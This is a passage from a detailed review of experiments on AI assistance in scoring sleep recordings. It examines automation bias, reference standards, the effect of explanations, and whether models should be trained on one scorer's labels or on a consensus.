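The researchers chose a single hour of one person's sleep, with clean signals and several changes of stage. The sleeper had worn the sensors of a standard PSG and, at the same time, a simpler set, mostly on the forehead and around the eyes, that people can put on themselves at home. Sixteen technologists from eleven countries scored the 120 epochs of each recording, then scored both recordings again a week later. For each recording, suggestions appeared in only one of the two sessions, and on only half of that session's epochs.

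All the suggestions came from one technologist, who had scored both recordings beforehand. Half appeared with a scientist emoji, as a human colleague's opinion, and half with a robot emoji, as the output of an AI program. No program produced any of them, so the comparison tests only the effect of the label.

The researchers made 20% of the suggestions wrong, roughly the rate at which human scorers disagree. Holm's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the substitutions: Wake became N1, N1 became N2, N2 became N3, and N3 and REM became N2. Human scorers often confuse these stages, so the errors were plausible. Technologists would probably have rejected more obvious errors more often.

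The reference standard was the majority vote of the technologists' unaided scorings of the standard recording. The researchers used it for the self-applied recording too, since both sets of sensors had captured the same sleep. Unaided scoring of the standard recording has a slight advantage, because each technologist's labels counted towards the majority vote they were compared with. On the self-applied recording, a technologist could read the forehead signals sensibly and still be marked wrong.

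### Accuracy and speed

The technologists' labels matched the reference standard on the following shares of epochs:

| | Standard recording | Self-applied recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without suggestions | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Epochs with a correct suggestion | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Epochs with an incorrect suggestion | 82.1% | 74.2% |

With correct suggestions, the technologists' accuracy was 5.4 percentage points above the unaided average on the standard recording and 6.5 points above it on the self-applied one. With incorrect suggestions, it was 3.3 and 7.3 points below that average, respectively. They still matched the majority on most epochs where the suggestion was wrong, so they were not simply copying the suggestions.

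Technologists also took longer to score an epoch when the suggestion was wrong. On both recordings they averaged 2.2 seconds per epoch with an incorrect suggestion, compared with 2.0 seconds unaided. With a correct suggestion they took 1.9 seconds on the standard recording and 2.1 on the self-applied one. They may have slowed down because they noticed a conflict between the suggestion and the signals, or because those epochs were harder.

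The researchers estimate that suggestions could cut a two-hour scoring job by 17 minutes, but they base this on the 0.3-second difference between correct and incorrect suggestions on the standard recording. A laboratory would want to compare suggestions with no suggestions, and in that comparison the suggestions added about a tenth of a second per epoch. More accurate suggestions might save time.

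### Difficult epochs or misleading advice?

By the reference standard, about 32% of the suggestions on the standard recording and 42% on the self-applied one were wrong, well above the planned 20%. The technologist who supplied the suggestions had matched the majority on only 76% of epochs before the researchers altered any. At least 12 percentage points of the error rate on the standard recording were therefore unplanned, as were at least 22 on the self-applied one, or more than half of its wrong suggestions.

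The unplanned errors fell on epochs where the source scorer disagreed with most colleagues. Such epochs are probably ambiguous, so technologists would score them less accurately even without a suggestion. Correct suggestions mostly appeared where the source scorer and the majority agreed, which tends to happen on easier epochs. Comparing accuracy on either group with the average for the whole hour therefore mixes the effect of the suggestion with the difficulty of the epoch.

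A calculation with invented but plausible figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose the source scorer matched the majority on 72% of the self-applied epochs. Making a fifth of the suggestions wrong would leave 0.8 × 72%, or about 58%, correct, as in the experiment. Suppose also that unaided technologists matched the majority on 88% of the epochs where the source scorer also did, and on 65% of the rest. Their overall accuracy would be 0.72 × 88% + 0.28 × 65%, or 81.6%, almost exactly the real unaided figure.

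If the technologists ignore every suggestion, their accuracy is 88% on epochs with correct suggestions, because these are all easier epochs. Incorrect suggestions cover the harder 28% of epochs plus a fifth of the easier ones (14.4% of the total), so accuracy there is (0.28 × 65 + 0.144 × 88) / 0.424, or about 73%. The experiment found 88.0% and 74.2%, respectively. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce the whole pattern on the self-applied recording, although this does not show that they did.

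To separate the two, the researchers could check how the same technologists, in their unaided session, scored each epoch that had a wrong suggestion. They could also count how often a technologist who had been right unaided switched to the wrong stage shown on the screen. A switch from N2 to N3 after seeing "N3" is better evidence of influence than a switch to N1. The researchers should analyse the planted errors separately, because those errors did not arise from the source scorer's difficulty with the epoch.

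A new experiment could randomly give each technologist a correct suggestion, an incorrect one or none for each epoch. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, used a similar method with chest X-rays. They gave 265 physicians eight cases each, six with an accurate diagnosis and two with an inaccurate one, assigned at random. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. Case difficulty cannot explain this gap, because the same X-ray came with accurate advice for some physicians and inaccurate advice for others. But the study had no unaided group, so it does not show how much of the gap came from accurate advice helping and how much from inaccurate advice misleading.

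About 28% of the radiologists accepted all the inaccurate advice they received, and another 28% rejected all of it. If sleep technologists varied as much, ScoreCraft's averages would combine some people who were hardly affected with others who followed most wrong suggestions.

### A fairer comparison of whole sessions

Comparing whole sessions avoids the problem of differences in difficulty between epochs, because the technologists scored the same 120 epochs with and without suggestions. On the standard recording, accuracy did not differ significantly between sessions. On the self-applied recording, it fell from 81.5% without suggestions to 78.3% with them, which is the experiment's best evidence that poor suggestions can make scoring worse. However, the reported p-value of 0.006 is probably too low, because the test compared individual labels, which all came from 16 people scoring one hour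 of sleep.

The fall is hard to reconcile with the accuracy on epochs that had suggestions. Weighting the two self-applied figures by the frequency of each kind of suggestion gives 0.576 × 88.0 + 0.424 × 74.2, or about 82%, slightly above the unaided 81.5%. Half of the session's epochs had no suggestion, so a session average of 78.3% would require accuracy of only about 74% on those epochs.

Perhaps the epochs without suggestions were harder. In that case the epochs with suggestions were easier than average, and the technologists would have scored about 89% on them unaided, so 82% was a considerable loss. Or technologists may have become less careful, or more distracted, on epochs where no suggestion appeared. This would matter for uncertainty-guided review, which may also show labels for some epochs and hide them for others. Part of the mismatch could come from how the researchers counted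 revisions. They recorded 9,158 labels, but 16 people labelling 480 epochs once each would produce 7,680.

### The label "human" or "AI"

Accuracy did not differ significantly between suggestions labelled as human, with the scientist emoji, and those labelled as AI, with the robot emoji. With correct suggestions on the standard recording, technologists scored 90.4% of epochs accurately under the human label and 93.6% under the AI label. On the self-applied recording the order reversed, with 91.0% under the human label and 86.8% under the AI label.

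The raw percentages are safer to use than the paper's statistical model, because the model's results differ between the text and the table. The model uses odds, here the number of accurate labels for each inaccurate one. For correct, human-labelled suggestions on the standard recording, the text gives odds of 8.25, or 89.2% accuracy, while the table gives 10.49, or 91.3%. Multiplying out the table's odds ratios also implies accuracy of only 62% to 66% with wrong suggestions on the self-applied recording, well below the raw 74.2%.

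Even taken at face value, the table is compatible with a sizeable effect of the label. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label's odds ratio is 0.78 to 1.90, so with correct suggestions on the standard recording, the label might lower accuracy from 91% to 89% or raise it to 95%. For automation bias, it matters more whether people follow *wrong* suggestions more readily when they seem to come from AI. The interval for that comparison, 0.65 to 1.72, includes substantial effects in both directions. The researchers interpret the lack of a significant difference as a sign of high "clinical acquiescence", their term for willingness to adopt AI assistance. That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 16 people could easily miss a real effect.

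The technologists seem to have noticed the labels, since all 13 who answered the follow-up questionnaire said they could easily tell the two kinds of suggestion apart. But each technologist saw both kinds, and may have learned over time that neither was more reliable. Gaube and colleagues showed each physician only one label, partly to stop physicians from adjusting their ratings to fit their existing views of AI. In that study, radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses.

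A follow-up that gave 222 physicians only correct advice did find an effect (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis when the X-ray had no marks showing where the problem was (odds ratio 2.10, interval 1.22 to 3.59). With marks, the estimated odds ratio was only about 1.2. The AI label raised average accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, a difference that the ScoreCraft experiment was too small to detect reliably. The follow-up's statistical model also allowed for differences between physicians and between cases.

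A label can also change how long people take to decide without changing their decision. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), lay people accepted or rejected advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. Participants in the first experiment accepted human and AI advice about equally often but took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI advice. Based on their model, the researchers attributed the delay to caution, meaning that people wanted more evidence before they responded. ScoreCraft's timings show no consistent delay for AI suggestions. Technologists spent longer on wrong human suggestions than on wrong AI ones with the standard recording, but longer on the wrong AI suggestions with the self-applied one.

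The effect of a label may also depend on what people know about the adviser. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, participants gave human advice more weight when human and AI advisers were equally reliable, but not when accuracy varied between advisers. ScoreCraft's robot emoji stood for an unnamed program with no track record. Technologists would soon learn where their own laboratory's program tends to go wrong, and might then trust it more or less.

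### Why unfamiliar signals may increase reliance

Most of the technologists had never scored a self-applied recording before the experiment, and the rules for scoring one are less settled. The researchers think this could explain why wrong suggestions were associated with a larger drop on the self-applied recording. This is reasonable, since people who are unsure how to read a signal have less reason to overrule a suggestion. But that recording also had more unplanned errors, so more of its drop may have come from difficult epochs.

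Other experiments support the idea that people rely more on advice when they are less sure of their own judgement. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked lay people to estimate how many people were in a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise their answer. Participants moved further towards the advice when the photograph was harder, and this increase was larger when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6%, compared with 4.3% for qualified radiographers.

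Specialists working in their own field may have the opposite problem. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. They had formed an opinion before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to change it. The Esslingen arousal study compares assistance given before manual scoring with assistance given afterwards.

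ScoreCraft's technologists also had to choose a stage for every epoch. In routine review, the software has already scored the whole night, and a technologist can accept a label by leaving it unchanged, which may make wrong labels easier to miss. Fatigue could lead to more missed errors over 960 epochs, whereas the experiment deliberately kept its sessions short.

Holm also describes a small trial in which three technologists scored full-night recordings with and without aSAGA, the model that flags its uncertain epochs. The least experienced technologist took 111 minutes per recording without it and 46 minutes with it, though not on the same recordings. Afterwards, this technologist wondered about "an unconscious bias to lean towards" the suggested stage.

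## The Esslingen arousal study: assistance that moves scorers towards the model's training labels

The suggestions in the ScoreCraft experiment came from a colleague, and some were deliberately wrong. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) instead tested help from a working model, which they had trained on the routine labels of one German hospital, Klinikum Esslingen. Eight professional scorers marked arousals with and without the model's help. With it, their marks came much closer to the hospital's labels but no closer to a consensus of scorers.

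### The hospital's labels and the model

The hospital's labels cover 113 recordings from 2021 and 2022, each scored by one of about five professionals. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2024) report in *Comprehensive Polysomnography (CPS) Dataset* that these scorers came from the company NRI Medizintechnik and started from the suggestions of the recording software, DOMINO. The labels therefore reflect the styles of a few people, and perhaps DOMINO's suggestions. A model trained on them learns these patterns along with the signs of an arousal.

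*ALPEC* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all of the hospital's routine arousal labels are exactly three seconds long, because that is the labelling program's default. Only the start times are useful, so the researchers trained the model to estimate the probability that an arousal is starting at each moment.

The model marks an arousal when this estimate passes a limit. The researchers chose the limit that gave the best F2 score, which resembles F1 but gives recall more weight than precision. A model with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 has an F2 of 0.78, and one with these figures reversed has an F2 of 0.55, although both have an F1 of 0.64. The researchers reasoned that a clinician can reject a false mark but may never notice a missing one, so the model errs towards marking too many arousals rather than too few.

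All eight scorers had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Many other experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that they would be giving away their expertise. Those who agreed may have been more open to the technology than their colleagues.

After practising on one recording, each scorer worked through about three hours of four others, from the start of the night until 1 a.m. On two of them, the scorer marked arousals by hand and then reviewed the result with the model's suggestions on the screen. On the other two, the suggestions were visible from the start. In each pair, only one recording came with explanations of the suggestions. The researchers randomised the order of the four sessions, but each recording was assigned the same condition for every scorer.

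### How much the scorers differed on their own

The scorers worked unaided only on the first two recordings, which they marked by hand. In about six hours of recording, one scorer marked 48 arousals (about 8 per hour) and another marked 212 (about 35 per hour). Physicians use the arousal index, the number of arousals per hour of sleep, to judge how disturbed a patient's sleep is, so the same two patients would seem to have mildly or severely disturbed sleep depending on the scorer. For the same hours, the hospital's labels contained 160 arousals and the model marked 210.

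Mean pairwise kappa was about 0.12, with the hospital's labels counted as a ninth scorer. This figure exaggerates the disagreement compared with other studies, because the researchers grouped marks that were close in time and calculated kappa only over groups that at least two scorers had marked. The long stretches that nobody marked did not count as agreement. Other researchers divide the whole night into short segments and compare those. Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, did this with one-second segments and found a median kappa of 0.46 between scorers from seven centres. Even so, a fourfold difference in the number of arousals is large by any method.

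Kraft and colleagues describe some scorers as marking sparsely and others densely, but this accounts for only part of the disagreement. Scorers 2 and 7 made almost the same number of marks, 99 and 102, but 40 of scorer 2's marks and 61 of scorer 7's matched the consensus, so they must often have marked different places.

### Better by one standard, unchanged by the other

The researchers built the consensus from the unaided scoring of all eight participants and the hospital's labels. They first grouped marks less than about ten seconds apart and dropped any mark that only one scorer had made. An algorithm then alternated between estimating how reliable each scorer was and how likely each group was to be a real arousal, until the estimates settled. Groups that were more likely real than not became the consensus, which contained 76 arousals, fewer than half the number in the hospital's labels.

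The table compares unaided scoring with the same scorers' work after they had checked it against the model's suggestions. It combines the recordings with and without explanations.

| Reference standard | Measure | Unaided scorers | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's labels | F1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| | Precision | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| | Recall | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
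| Consensus | F1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| | Precision | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| | Recall | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Against the hospital's labels, all eight scorers improved, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Against the consensus, the average F1 did not change (p = 0.92). The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −0.03 to 0.04, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for these scorers and recordings. (The unaided averages for the consensus include the hospital's labels as a ninth scorer. For the eight participants alone, recall rose from 0.67 and precision fell from 0.52.)

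Scorer 1's corrections show how both results can come from the same work:

| Scorer 1 | Arousals marked | Matching the hospital's labels | Matching the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 102 | 64 | 62 |
| After checking with AI | 133 | 86 | 64 |
| Change | +31 | +22 | +2 |

F1 is twice the number of matches, divided by the sum of the scorer's marks and the reference events. Against the hospital's 160 arousals, scorer 1's F1 rose from 2 × 64 / (102 + 160) = 0.49 to 2 × 86 / (133 + 160) = 0.59. Against the 76 in the consensus, it fell from 2 × 62 / (102 + 76) = 0.70 to 2 × 64 / (133 + 76) = 0.61. Scorer 1 had agreed with the consensus better than anyone else before the check, but the corrections moved this person's scoring closer to the hospital's and further from the other scorers'.

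The formula also shows that extra marks raise F1 if the share of them that match the reference standard is more than half the current F1. The check left each scorer with an average of 47 more marks. About 30 of these (64%) matched the hospital's labels, far above the 21% needed to improve an F1 of 0.42. Only about 13 (27%) matched the consensus, where the break-even share was 28%, so the gain in recall and the loss in precision cancelled out almost exactly.

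Scorers' agreement with the hospital's labels was also very easy to improve. An average scorer had found 58 of the hospital's 160 arousals, while the model had found 130. At least 72 of the suggestions that the scorer had not yet marked would therefore match the hospital's labels, and at most 80 would not. If a scorer had accepted these suggestions at random, at least 47% of those accepted would have matched the hospital's labels on average, and F1 would have risen substantially.

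The same problem affects any study that judges assistance against the labels used to train the model. If the model reproduces those labels better than people do, almost anyone who follows its advice will appear to improve, whether or not the advice is medically sound. Such a result shows that the advice influenced people, but a study needs labels from another source to show that they became more accurate.

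Kraft and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the consensus "more suitable for claims of objective correctness" and say that assistance helps when the aim is to match a specified standard. However, they chose the hospital's labels as the main standard for their statistical tests, and they conclude that teams of scorers and AI "become more accurate", which is true only by that standard.

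The consensus is also an imperfect reference because it includes the scorers' own unaided marks, which gives unaided scoring an advantage. It also comes from people who often disagreed, so a real arousal that only the hospital's scorer and the model marked would count as a false alarm. Assistance could therefore have had a small benefit that the unchanged F1 of 0.57 doesn't show.

Pitkänen and colleagues' study suggests a better source of labels. They trained a model on American recordings and tested it on the 50 recordings that ten scorers had labelled for Nikkonen and colleagues' project. The model's median F1 with the individual scorers was 0.61, compared with 0.57 among the scorers themselves. None of the ten had supplied training labels, so the model could not have learned their habits. They tested the model on its own, but a study of assistance could use a similar panel of people who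 neither labelled the training data nor took part in the experiment.

Another option would be to give half the scorers suggestions from a model trained at a different hospital. If each group's scores moved towards the labels used to train its model, the benefit would be mostly conformity. If both groups' scores moved towards those of an independent panel, the scoring would have improved.

### Many additions, few deletions

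When the scorers checked their work, they added many arousals and removed very few. Half of them deleted nothing on the recording with explanations, and only one deleted anything on the recording without them.

The model and the interface both encouraged this. The model suggested many arousals to add, and the interface displayed each one for the scorer to accept. There was no comparable prompt to delete a mark, since a mark the model didn't support simply had no matching suggestion. One scorer reported rechecking marks for that reason. Scorers could also ignore suggestions they disagreed with, without having to reject them.

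Kraft and colleagues conclude that, judged by the consensus, scorers generally could not tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. This seems slightly too harsh, because participants accepted a somewhat larger share of the correct suggestions. The average participant had missed 25 of the 76 consensus arousals. The model had marked nearly all of these 25, and participants added about half of them. They also added 34 of the model's 137 marks that were not in the consensus. Some of the 137 were already among their own marks, so they accepted between 25% and 42% of the rest. This assumes that nearly all the additions were accepted suggestions. Most additions were still wrong by the consensus because there were so many more wrong suggestions than right ones.

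Scorer 5 relied on the model most. This person marked 212 arousals by hand, more than anyone else, and had 311 after the checks. The 311 included all but one of the consensus arousals, but 236 of them were not in the consensus. In the session with suggestions from the start and no explanations, scorer 5 looked only at the model's marks and accepted nearly all of them. The session took five minutes, while the median for that condition was 18. Afterwards, scorer 5 wrote that the model had marked 95% of arousals correctly.

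With this shortcut, Scorer 5 produced the most accurate total of any participant for that recording by the hospital's standard, because the model happened to perform well on it. A laboratory that audited its staff against the model's training labels could therefore give the highest mark to the person who had checked least.

Looking only at the model's suggestions would be riskier in routine work, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which the model performed well so that scorers could benefit from it. Across the 14 recordings set aside for testing, the model's recall against the hospital's labels ranged from 0.62 to 0.97 and its precision from 0.36 to 0.77. On the recording with the lowest recall, a scorer who checked only the suggestions would miss more than a third of the arousals that the hospital had marked.

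### The 30% advantage of explanations

The abstract reports that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the model to check finished work. This figure is based on the scorers' F1 divided by the model's F1 on the same recording, with the hospital's labels as the reference standard.

| Assistance | Scorers' F1 with AI | AI's own F1 | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
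| After manual scoring, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| After manual scoring, without | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| From the start, without | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |

The 30% is the relative increase in the ratio from 0.69 to 0.90. The scorers' F1 was only 13% higher with explanations (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the increase arises because the model did worse on the recording scored with explanations, which raised the scorers' result relative to the model's. When help came from the start, the scorers' F1 was lower with explanations, although the ratio was slightly higher.

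The researchers used the ratio because the model's performance varied between recordings, which made plain F1 scores hard to compare. But dividing by the model's F1 does not make two recordings equally difficult for people. Every scorer saw the same recording with explanations and the other without, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from that of the recording. Swapping the recordings for half the scorers would have solved this.

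Agreeing with the model also raises the ratio. A scorer who accepts every suggestion and adds nothing gets exactly 1. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio may reflect "trust, compliance, or alignment, but not necessarily improvement". The 30% is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve scoring, because they may simply make people follow the model more closely.

The most useful comparison is between each scorer's results before and after the check on the same recording. The researchers report this for the number of arousals, scoring accuracy against the hospital's total, with 1 as a perfect match. Accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with explanations and from 0.73 to 0.78 without them, but neither gain was statistically significant.

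The explanations gave the scorers a reason to be cautious. For each suggestion, the screen showed the ten signals that had contributed most and marked the parts that mattered with dots. It also showed the model's confidence over time and the threshold it had to pass. Another chart ranked the signals by overall importance, with abdominal breathing movements, pulse and chest movements at the top. Under the AASM rules, however, an arousal is a change in the EEG. Breathing and pulse often change at the same time, but those changes cannot establish an arousal by themselves.

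Some scorers noticed the mismatch. One wrote that the model used very different data from what a scorer normally considers, and another wanted it to prioritise EEG changes. Several pointed out that it marked arousals while the patient was awake, which the rules do not allow. Others found the additional signals persuasive, including one who had overlooked leg movements and decided that the model was right.

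It is also uncertain how faithfully the dots represented the model's reasoning. The researchers compared their explanation method with a second one on a single arousal, and for most signals the two methods agreed only weakly about which moments mattered. Yet all eight scorers called the explanations completely understandable and said they helped in checking suggestions. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the model at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. The technicians in Hwang and colleagues' study likewise found sleep stages more convincing when they came with explanations, but did not correct more errors.

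### Help from the start or afterwards

The timing of the help affected the total number of arousals more clearly than explanations did. Scorers who had help from the start without explanations marked 43% fewer arousals than the hospital had, while those who used help with explanations to check their manual scoring marked 14% fewer. Kraft and colleagues conclude that using the help as a check after manual scoring gives more accurate totals, and they recommend it for audits, teaching and complex cases.

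This result also depends on the hospital's standard, which contained more arousals than the scorers marked by hand. Scorers who add suggestions to a finished set of marks and delete almost nothing end up with more marks, which brings their totals closer to a standard like this one but would move them further from a sparser one. The timing conditions also used different recordings, so some of the difference may come from the patients.

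A later check has one advantage that does not depend on the reference standard. The laboratory keeps a record of the scorer's unaided marks, so it can see exactly what the model changed. When suggestions are visible from the start, nobody can tell what the scorer would have marked without them. Trials with physicians have tested more directly whether the order of opinions affects a diagnosis.

Sessions with a later check took about twice as long as those with help from the start, and explanations roughly doubled the time again. At the median pace, scoring only the arousals in three hours of recording took 66 minutes in the slowest arrangement. The researchers expect explanations to take less time with practice, partly because the study required scorers to engage with them and several sped up after the first few. They do not expect the same of the later check, because it always requires a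 second pass through the recording. One scorer felt that explanations made the work much faster, which was true when help came from the start, but the same person took about twice as long with them in the later check.

Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the suggestions from the start. One of them added that this was easier for experienced scorers but "somewhat tempting for newcomers". Seven said they would use the system as it was or with minor changes. Four wanted the model to mark fewer arousals, and one explained that it was better to add a few missed arousals than to delete many.

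An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how much time help from the start can save. In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022) asked twelve technologists from one Dutch sleep centre to mark arousals in five recordings by hand. At least four months later, the technologists corrected a program's marks on the same recordings without being told they had seen them before. Correcting was 1.26 times as fast as scoring by hand for arousals, and 2.41 times as fast for leg movements, which are easier to detect automatically.

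### The case for a shared standard

Kraft and colleagues regard the scorers' movement towards the hospital's labels as a benefit in itself. If assistance leads scorers to apply the same standard, even a partly arbitrary one, a patient's result depends less on who scores the recording, and physicians can compare results between patients and over time.

The study offers some support for this argument. The standard deviation of the scorers' F1 against the hospital's labels fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The number of arousals they marked is stronger evidence. Excluding scorer 5, the totals ranged from 48 to 124 before the checks and from 112 to 162 afterwards, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Scorer 5 moved further away from everyone else, which suggests that a model that marks many arousals can bring scorers who mark few closer to the others but does little to restrain someone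 who already marks too many.

Agreement about individual arousals is harder to judge. The standard deviation of the eight scorers' F1 against the consensus fell only from about 0.11 to 0.09. In the Dutch experiment, where all twelve technologists corrected the same draft, average pairwise kappa for arousals rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Some of that rise may reflect marks in the draft that nobody changed. Alvarez-Estevez (2026), in *PSG-IPA*, has since published the drafts along with the manual and corrected scoring, so other researchers can measure how far each technologist moved towards the program. According to the dataset's usage notes, the corrected scoring depends on the program that produced the draft, and there is no clear way to decide which expert is the best reference.

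The quality of a shared standard depends on the labels behind it. In Esslingen, these came from about five people who had worked from another program's suggestions, and nobody had chosen them as a standard for other laboratories. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that experts should agree on a scoring standard before such systems are widely used. Until then, a laboratory that adopts one should expect its results to shift. The average scorer marked 44% more arousals after checking with the model, so a patient who returned for a second recording could appear to be sleeping worse when only the scoring method had changed.

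## Training a model on one scorer's labels or on several

In Esslingen, help from a model moved scorers towards the labels it was trained on, so it matters whose labels developers choose. They can train a model on one scorer's labels, on the consensus of several scorers, or on thousands of recordings scored by many people. They can also adapt the finished model to the person who uses it.

Much of the evidence on this choice comes from the two Dreem open datasets. One contains full PSGs from 25 healthy volunteers, recorded at a French military research institute, and the other PSGs from 55 patients with obstructive sleep apnoea, recorded at Stanford. Five experienced scorers from three sleep centres labelled every night, so researchers can change the labels while keeping the signals the same.

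Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, report how often all five scorers agreed:

| Stage | Healthy volunteers | Patients with sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 59% | 57% |
| Wake | 67% | 72% |
| N1 | 12% | 12% |
| N2 | 61% | 56% |
| N3 | 57% | 35% |
| REM | 65% | 70% |

A consensus depends on whose labels are counted and how ties are settled. The consensus supplied with each dataset uses four of the five scorers, leaving out the one who agreed least with the majority. In the sleep apnoea set, the excluded scorer had an agreement score of 0.87, while three of the other four had 0.88. Vallat and Walker (2021), in *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, instead counted all five votes and settled ties in favour of the scorer who agreed best with the others on that night. When they tested a human scorer, they rebuilt the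 consensus from the other four, so that no scorer was compared with a consensus that included their own labels.

### How a scorer's habits enter a model

Training adjusts a model to make its average penalty across epochs as small as possible. The penalty for each epoch is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the stage the scorer chose.

Suppose a scorer labels many epochs with about five seconds of slow waves, just short of the six the manual requires for N3, and calls 80% of them N3 and 20% N2. The model gets the lowest average penalty on such epochs by predicting 0.80 for N3 and 0.20 for N2. The program then outputs the most probable stage, so it labels *all* these epochs N3 and follows the habit more strictly than the scorer did. The model learns this habit the same way it learns what REM looks like, because both are regular patterns in the labels. Random slips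 have no pattern that would help it with new recordings, so they mostly add noise.

In *RobustSleepNet*, Guillot and Thorey (2021) measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They trained RobustSleepNet, a neural network that accepts any combination of PSG channels, on the same Dreem recordings with each scorer's labels in turn, and then with the consensus of the best four. They tested every version on seven other datasets using the macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the five sleep stages. The scorers are ranked here by how well they agreed with one another.

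| Training labels | Trained on sleep apnoea set | Trained on healthy set |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer ranked 1 | 65.3 | 59.8 |
| Scorer ranked 2 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
| Scorer ranked 3 | 64.1 | 59.5 |
| Scorer ranked 4 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Scorer ranked 5 | 58.7 | 53.8 |
| Consensus | 66.2 | 61.3 |

Guillot and Thorey report that training on the consensus raised F1 by 4% and 2.5%, which roughly matches the consensus model's lead in points over the average single-scorer model. Compared with the best single-scorer model, the consensus model gained only 0.9 points on the sleep apnoea set and lost 0.4 on the healthy set. A developer who chose the right scorer would therefore do about as well without a consensus. But the right scorer is hard to identify in advance, since the best model from the healthy set came from the scorer ranked fourth. The main benefit of a consensus is that it protects against choosing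 a bad scorer, which could lower F1 by more than seven points.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from scorers' habits and how much from carelessness, because either would make a model agree less with other people's labels. Researchers could separate the two by testing each model on new recordings that its own scorer and several colleagues had labelled. If a model matched its own scorer better than equally careful colleagues did, it would have learned that scorer's habits.

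### The case for adapting to the user

Phan and Mikkelsen assume that a model trained on one scorer's labels will overfit to that person's style, and they call such a model a "digital twin" of the scorer. They argue that it will disagree with another clinician about as much as two human scorers disagree with each other, so it should gradually adjust to each new user. They treat this as a separate problem from adapting a model to a patient's physiology.

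In their proposal, uncertainty scores pick out the labels the user is likely to dispute, the user corrects them, and the model learns from the corrections. Besides the problem of confident errors, they point out that networks that learn from a stream of new examples can lose what they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting).

The practical argument for adaptation is that the responsible physician signs the report and must be able to defend it. A physician who disagrees with the software's scoring style must either correct many epochs or sign a night scored in a way they would not have chosen. The amount of correction depends on the physician. Guillot and Thorey also trained a version of RobustSleepNet on seven other datasets and compared its output for the healthy Dreem volunteers with each scorer's labels. F1 was 81.2 with the top-ranked scorer and 71.6 with the lowest-ranked, so the lowest-ranked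 scorer would have much more to correct.

Many of these corrections would replace one defensible label with another. Bakker and colleagues found that their program agreed with at least one expert on 98% to 99% of epochs. If competent scorers disagree about an epoch, using the label preferred by the physician who signs the report does little harm to that epoch's accuracy.

### The case against

A model that adapts to a scorer also learns that scorer's mistakes. Someone who confuses sweat artefacts with slow waves will train the model to do the same, and will then miss those errors when reviewing its output. Review works partly because the person and the software make different errors, and adaptation makes their errors more alike. The number of corrections would fall whether the model had improved or had only learned the scorer's errors, so a laboratory could not use that number to tell which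 had happened.

Patients' results would also depend on whose labels the model was trained on. According to Anderer and colleagues, the average N3 (deep sleep) per recording in Younes and colleagues' 2018 study ranged from 4 to 111 minutes across the ten technologists who scored it. In nearly all of the 70 recordings, the reported amount of N1 could have been well below or well above normal, depending on the scorer. If two clinics adapted their software to scorers at opposite ends of the N3 range, a patient who moved between them could seem to have lost most of their deep sleep. A health service that compared clinics, or followed one clinic over several years, could mistake a change of staff for a change in patients' sleep.

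Manual scoring already varies between clinics, so adapting a model to each clinic's scorer would preserve that variation rather than create it. However, the clinics would lose the consistency of a shared model. A scorer's habits may also persist after the scorer leaves, because the model will keep applying them until someone retrains it.

A reasonable compromise would be to adapt the software to its user only where experts are closely divided. In the healthy Dreem set, four of the five scorers agreed on 23% of epochs and three agreed on another 15%. The software could follow its user's preference when the vote is three to two, but keep the majority label and show the disagreement when the user would be outvoted four to one. A clinic with one scorer cannot sort epochs this way from its own labels, so it would need a model that estimates how a group of scorers would vote.

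### Physicians' styles in radiotherapy

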